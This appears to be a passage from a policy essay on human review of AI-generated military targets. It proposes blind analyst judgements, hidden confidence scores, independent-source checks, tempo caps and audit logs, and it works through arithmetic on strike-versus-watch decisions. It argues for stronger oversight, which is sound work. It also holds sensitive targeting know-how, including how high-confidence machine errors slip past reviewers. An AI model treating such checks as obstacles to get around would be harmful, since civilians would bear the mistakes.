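Suppose software has found a radar truck in an empty desert. In tests in that desert, the software's precision was 99.5 percent, and for the next six hours the commander has limited attacks to a square with no homes in it. Someone who demands a fresh judgement would still have a person look at the truck, while someone who accepts advance limits would say that the commander has already decided. The third view, which requires careful testing, is compatible with either procedure. With decision support, a person approves the target anyway, so the question is whether she must judge the evidence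 or may only confirm that the target falls within the limits.

Advance limits are defensible for the radar, because the features that make it a lawful target are stable and the commander has chosen an area without civilians. They are not enough for a building in a town, where the important facts include what the building is now and who is inside. Both advance limits and human review require testing, because a reviewer needs to know which mistakes to look for and a commander needs to know the error rate to set a sensible limit.

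### Measures that protect the reviewer's judgement

A force that wants reviewers to exercise judgement has to organise their work so that they can. The evidence for most of the measures it could take is indirect, because the experiments were done in other fields.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the machine's | Anchoring and automation bias | Several experiments outside targeting |
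| Hide the confidence score at first | Too much trust in a high number | Weak, since the label stays visible |
| Written reasons | Approval without judgement | Mostly argument |
| Separate finding from approving | Pressure to fill the list | Mixed, since each side may rely on the other |
| Check the age of the data | Outdated records | The Minab strike |
| Require independent sources | Mistakes that person and machine share | Arithmetic, and the Minab strike |
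| Cap the tempo | Too little time per target | Experiments on time pressure |
| Keep audit logs | Mistakes that nobody can reconstruct | Strikes that investigators could not explain |

The analyst needs to see the image without a label so that she can record her own judgement first. She writes down what she thinks the building is and how sure she is, and only then sees the proposal. If the two disagree, the building should come off the strike plan until someone resolves the disagreement, because otherwise she may just change her answer to match the proposal.

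The staff would also have to mix in buildings that the software had not flagged, or the reviewer could guess the label. Adding one building known to be harmless for every four proposals would increase the workload by 25 percent, but the force would learn how often its reviewers call a harmless building a depot. Airports use a similar test, in which software inserts images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether staff notice them.

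Hiding the confidence score, as Talbert proposes, is easier to arrange but removes only part of the machine's influence. It makes sense to hide the score for each building but still publish the tested error rate for the whole list. Knowing that one in ten similar proposals is wrong gives an analyst a reason to look carefully, whereas she can take "91 percent" next to a picture as a reason to stop.

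An analyst's written reason for labeling a building is useful only if it is specific to that building. "Consistent with militia activity" could describe a carpenter's workshop as well as a depot. A better form would have the analyst record what she saw and what would have changed her mind. She also has to write the answer herself, because a language model can produce a fluent justification for either label in seconds. Even then, staff under pressure may start copying old answers, so someone has to read a sample.

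Separating the people who find targets from those who approve them helps because an officer praised for a long list of targets has little reason to shorten it. But separation can make both groups careless. Before the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. Approvers therefore need to see which checks the finders made and have time to repeat the most important one.

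### Checking the record behind the label

A check on the age of the data can easily use the wrong date. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry, so a check on the date of the last review might have passed it. The supposed depot has images from last month, so a check on the newest item in its file would pass it. The relevant date is when someone last compared the label with a current image or report. Nobody has done this for the depot in four years.

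Commanders in the Iran campaign reportedly went ahead with strikes despite warnings about old intelligence. A hold would be stronger than a warning, because it would keep the target off the strike plan until a named officer lifted the hold and gave a reason. Holds would also delay strikes on many good targets, but a force could reduce the delay by updating its records before a campaign begins.

Two sources are independent if one could be wrong without the other being wrong for the same reason. The old database entry, a software label based on it and a language model's summary of both are a single source. The trucks and the phone connections are separate evidence, but they fit a workshop almost as well. A drone video of the yard or an entry in a business register could contradict the label. To show which evidence is independent, the software would have to give the origin of each item and count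 items with the same origin as one.

### Tempo and logs

A cap on tempo follows from the time that a review needs:

targets per day = hours of review available / hours needed per target

Thirty analysts on eight-hour shifts have 240 working hours a day between them. If a proper review takes an hour and a half, they can review 160 targets a day. A commander who wants to strike 340 a day needs 64 analysts in total, or she must explain which checks she will drop. The daily cap has to count every proposal that reaches the reviewers, because rejecting a bad one also takes time.

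The main objection is that an enemy can use the extra days to move launchers or fire them. That is a good reason to exempt targets that pose an immediate threat, but not fixed sites of little importance.

Audit logs help mostly after a strike. They would have shown whether software contributed to the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. The Senate committee's bill goes further than logging and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses may be the most useful entries because, when someone removes a building from the target list at the last minute, it is still standing and the force can find out what it was and how it got on the list.

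### Varying the checks with the machine's confidence

Reviewers cannot study every proposed target equally closely. A proposal from West Point would vary the human checks with the machine's confidence score, so that people concentrate on the targets with the lowest scores. This is efficient if those targets are the ones most likely to be mistakes.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 buildings and gives 700 of them a score above 95 percent. Fourteen of those 700 are wrong, as are 60 of the other 300. Analysts who study only the 300 see 60 of the 74 mistakes while doing less than a third of the work. If another 40 high-scoring buildings are wrong because of old records that the software treats as confirmation, the analysts see only 60 of 114 mistakes.

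| | Errors only where the software is less sure or unlucky | With 40 outdated records added |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among the 300 lower scores | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong among the 700 higher scores | 14 | 54 |
| Share of mistakes that analysts never see | 19% | 47% |

The proposal's main weakness is errors made with high confidence, and an outdated record is a likely cause of them. The school in Minab may have been such a case, although nobody has published Maven's score for it, if there was one.

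Analysts can gain some protection by also studying a random sample of the high-scoring buildings. If they study 70 of the 700, they should find one or two mistakes when 14 are wrong and about five when 54 are. If only 14 were wrong, they would find five or more less than 2 percent of the time, so finding that many should make the force stop trusting high scores. The sample works only if the analysts compare the buildings with fresh evidence. Even then, most of the 54 mistakes stay on the list until the staff have investigated the cause. Old data and nearby civilians should therefore trigger a full review at any score.

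Central Command has reportedly been using more AI to check targets since the Minab strike. This could help if the checking software searches sources that the targeting software did not use for schools, clinics and recent changes. If both programs use the same old database, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the target is valid, and it could even do harm because a reviewer who sees it may spend less time on the file. The best use of a second program is to find reasons against an attack and send them to a person with the authority to put it on hold. A force can test the checker before relying on it by running it on past target lists that contain known mistakes, including the Minab school.

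### The depot, with a price on haste

How much review the supposed depot needs depends on how likely the label is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be and how much would be lost by waiting. Destroying a real depot is still worth the commander's 100 points. We write p for the chance that the building is a depot, L for the harm of a mistaken attack (400 for the people in the workshop) and d for the loss from watching the building for two days. We assume that watching would settle what the building is.

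strike now = 100p − L(1 − p)

watch, then strike only a depot = 100p − d

Watching is better than striking now when d is smaller than L(1 − p). The value of destroying the depot does not affect this comparison, because the force destroys a real depot either way.

| Situation | Chance the label is right | Harm if it is wrong | Cost of delay needed to prefer acting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent, confirmed record | 98% | 400 | More than 8 points |
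| The software's rating | 91% | 400 | More than 36 points |
| An analyst notices the record's age | 60% | 400 | None is enough, since leaving the building alone scores higher |
| The software's rating, but the building might be a clinic | 91% | 1,600 | None is enough, for the same reason |
| Jamming a radio in the building instead of bombing it | 91% | 10 | More than about 1 point |

More checking is worthwhile when the data is old or many civilians may be present. An action the force can undo needs much less. This calculation helps the force decide how long to check, but it cannot make an attack lawful.

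The depot would first go on hold, since nobody has compared its label with current evidence for four years. An analyst would then spend 15 minutes on last month's images without seeing the label. If she wrote "workshop, timber in the yard", the building would stay off the plan because her reading disagreed with the label. If she wrote "depot", a colleague would spend an hour looking for evidence from another source, such as drone video or a business register. The commander would see the file only after these checks, and it would include any disagreement and the option of watching for two days.

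Not every target needs this much work. Suppose that of 340 targets a day, 200 are isolated military equipment and need half an hour of analyst time each, 100 need two hours each, and 40 in towns or with old records need eight hours each. The total is 620 hours a day, which would take 78 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Giving every target four hours would take 170 analysts and still leave too little time for the 40 hardest cases.

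An officer who wants to bomb the depot today would have to state in writing that a two-day delay would lose more than 36 points, over a third of the value of destroying the depot. That is hard to argue for a storage building when there is no sign that anyone is about to move its contents. The statement would also not be enough once someone had noticed how old the record was.

A missile launcher preparing to fire can justify a shorter check, because a hundred people could die during a full one. In five minutes an analyst can confirm on live video that the object is a launcher and look for people nearby, but she cannot trace every source or consult another team. Suppose that 5 in 100 strikes hit the wrong target after the shorter check and 1 in 100 after a full one. Over 50 urgent strikes, the shorter check would lead to about two more strikes on the wrong target. The commander who authorises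 it should sign for that estimate, limit it to targets that pose an immediate threat and let the permission expire after a day, so that the shorter check does not become routine.
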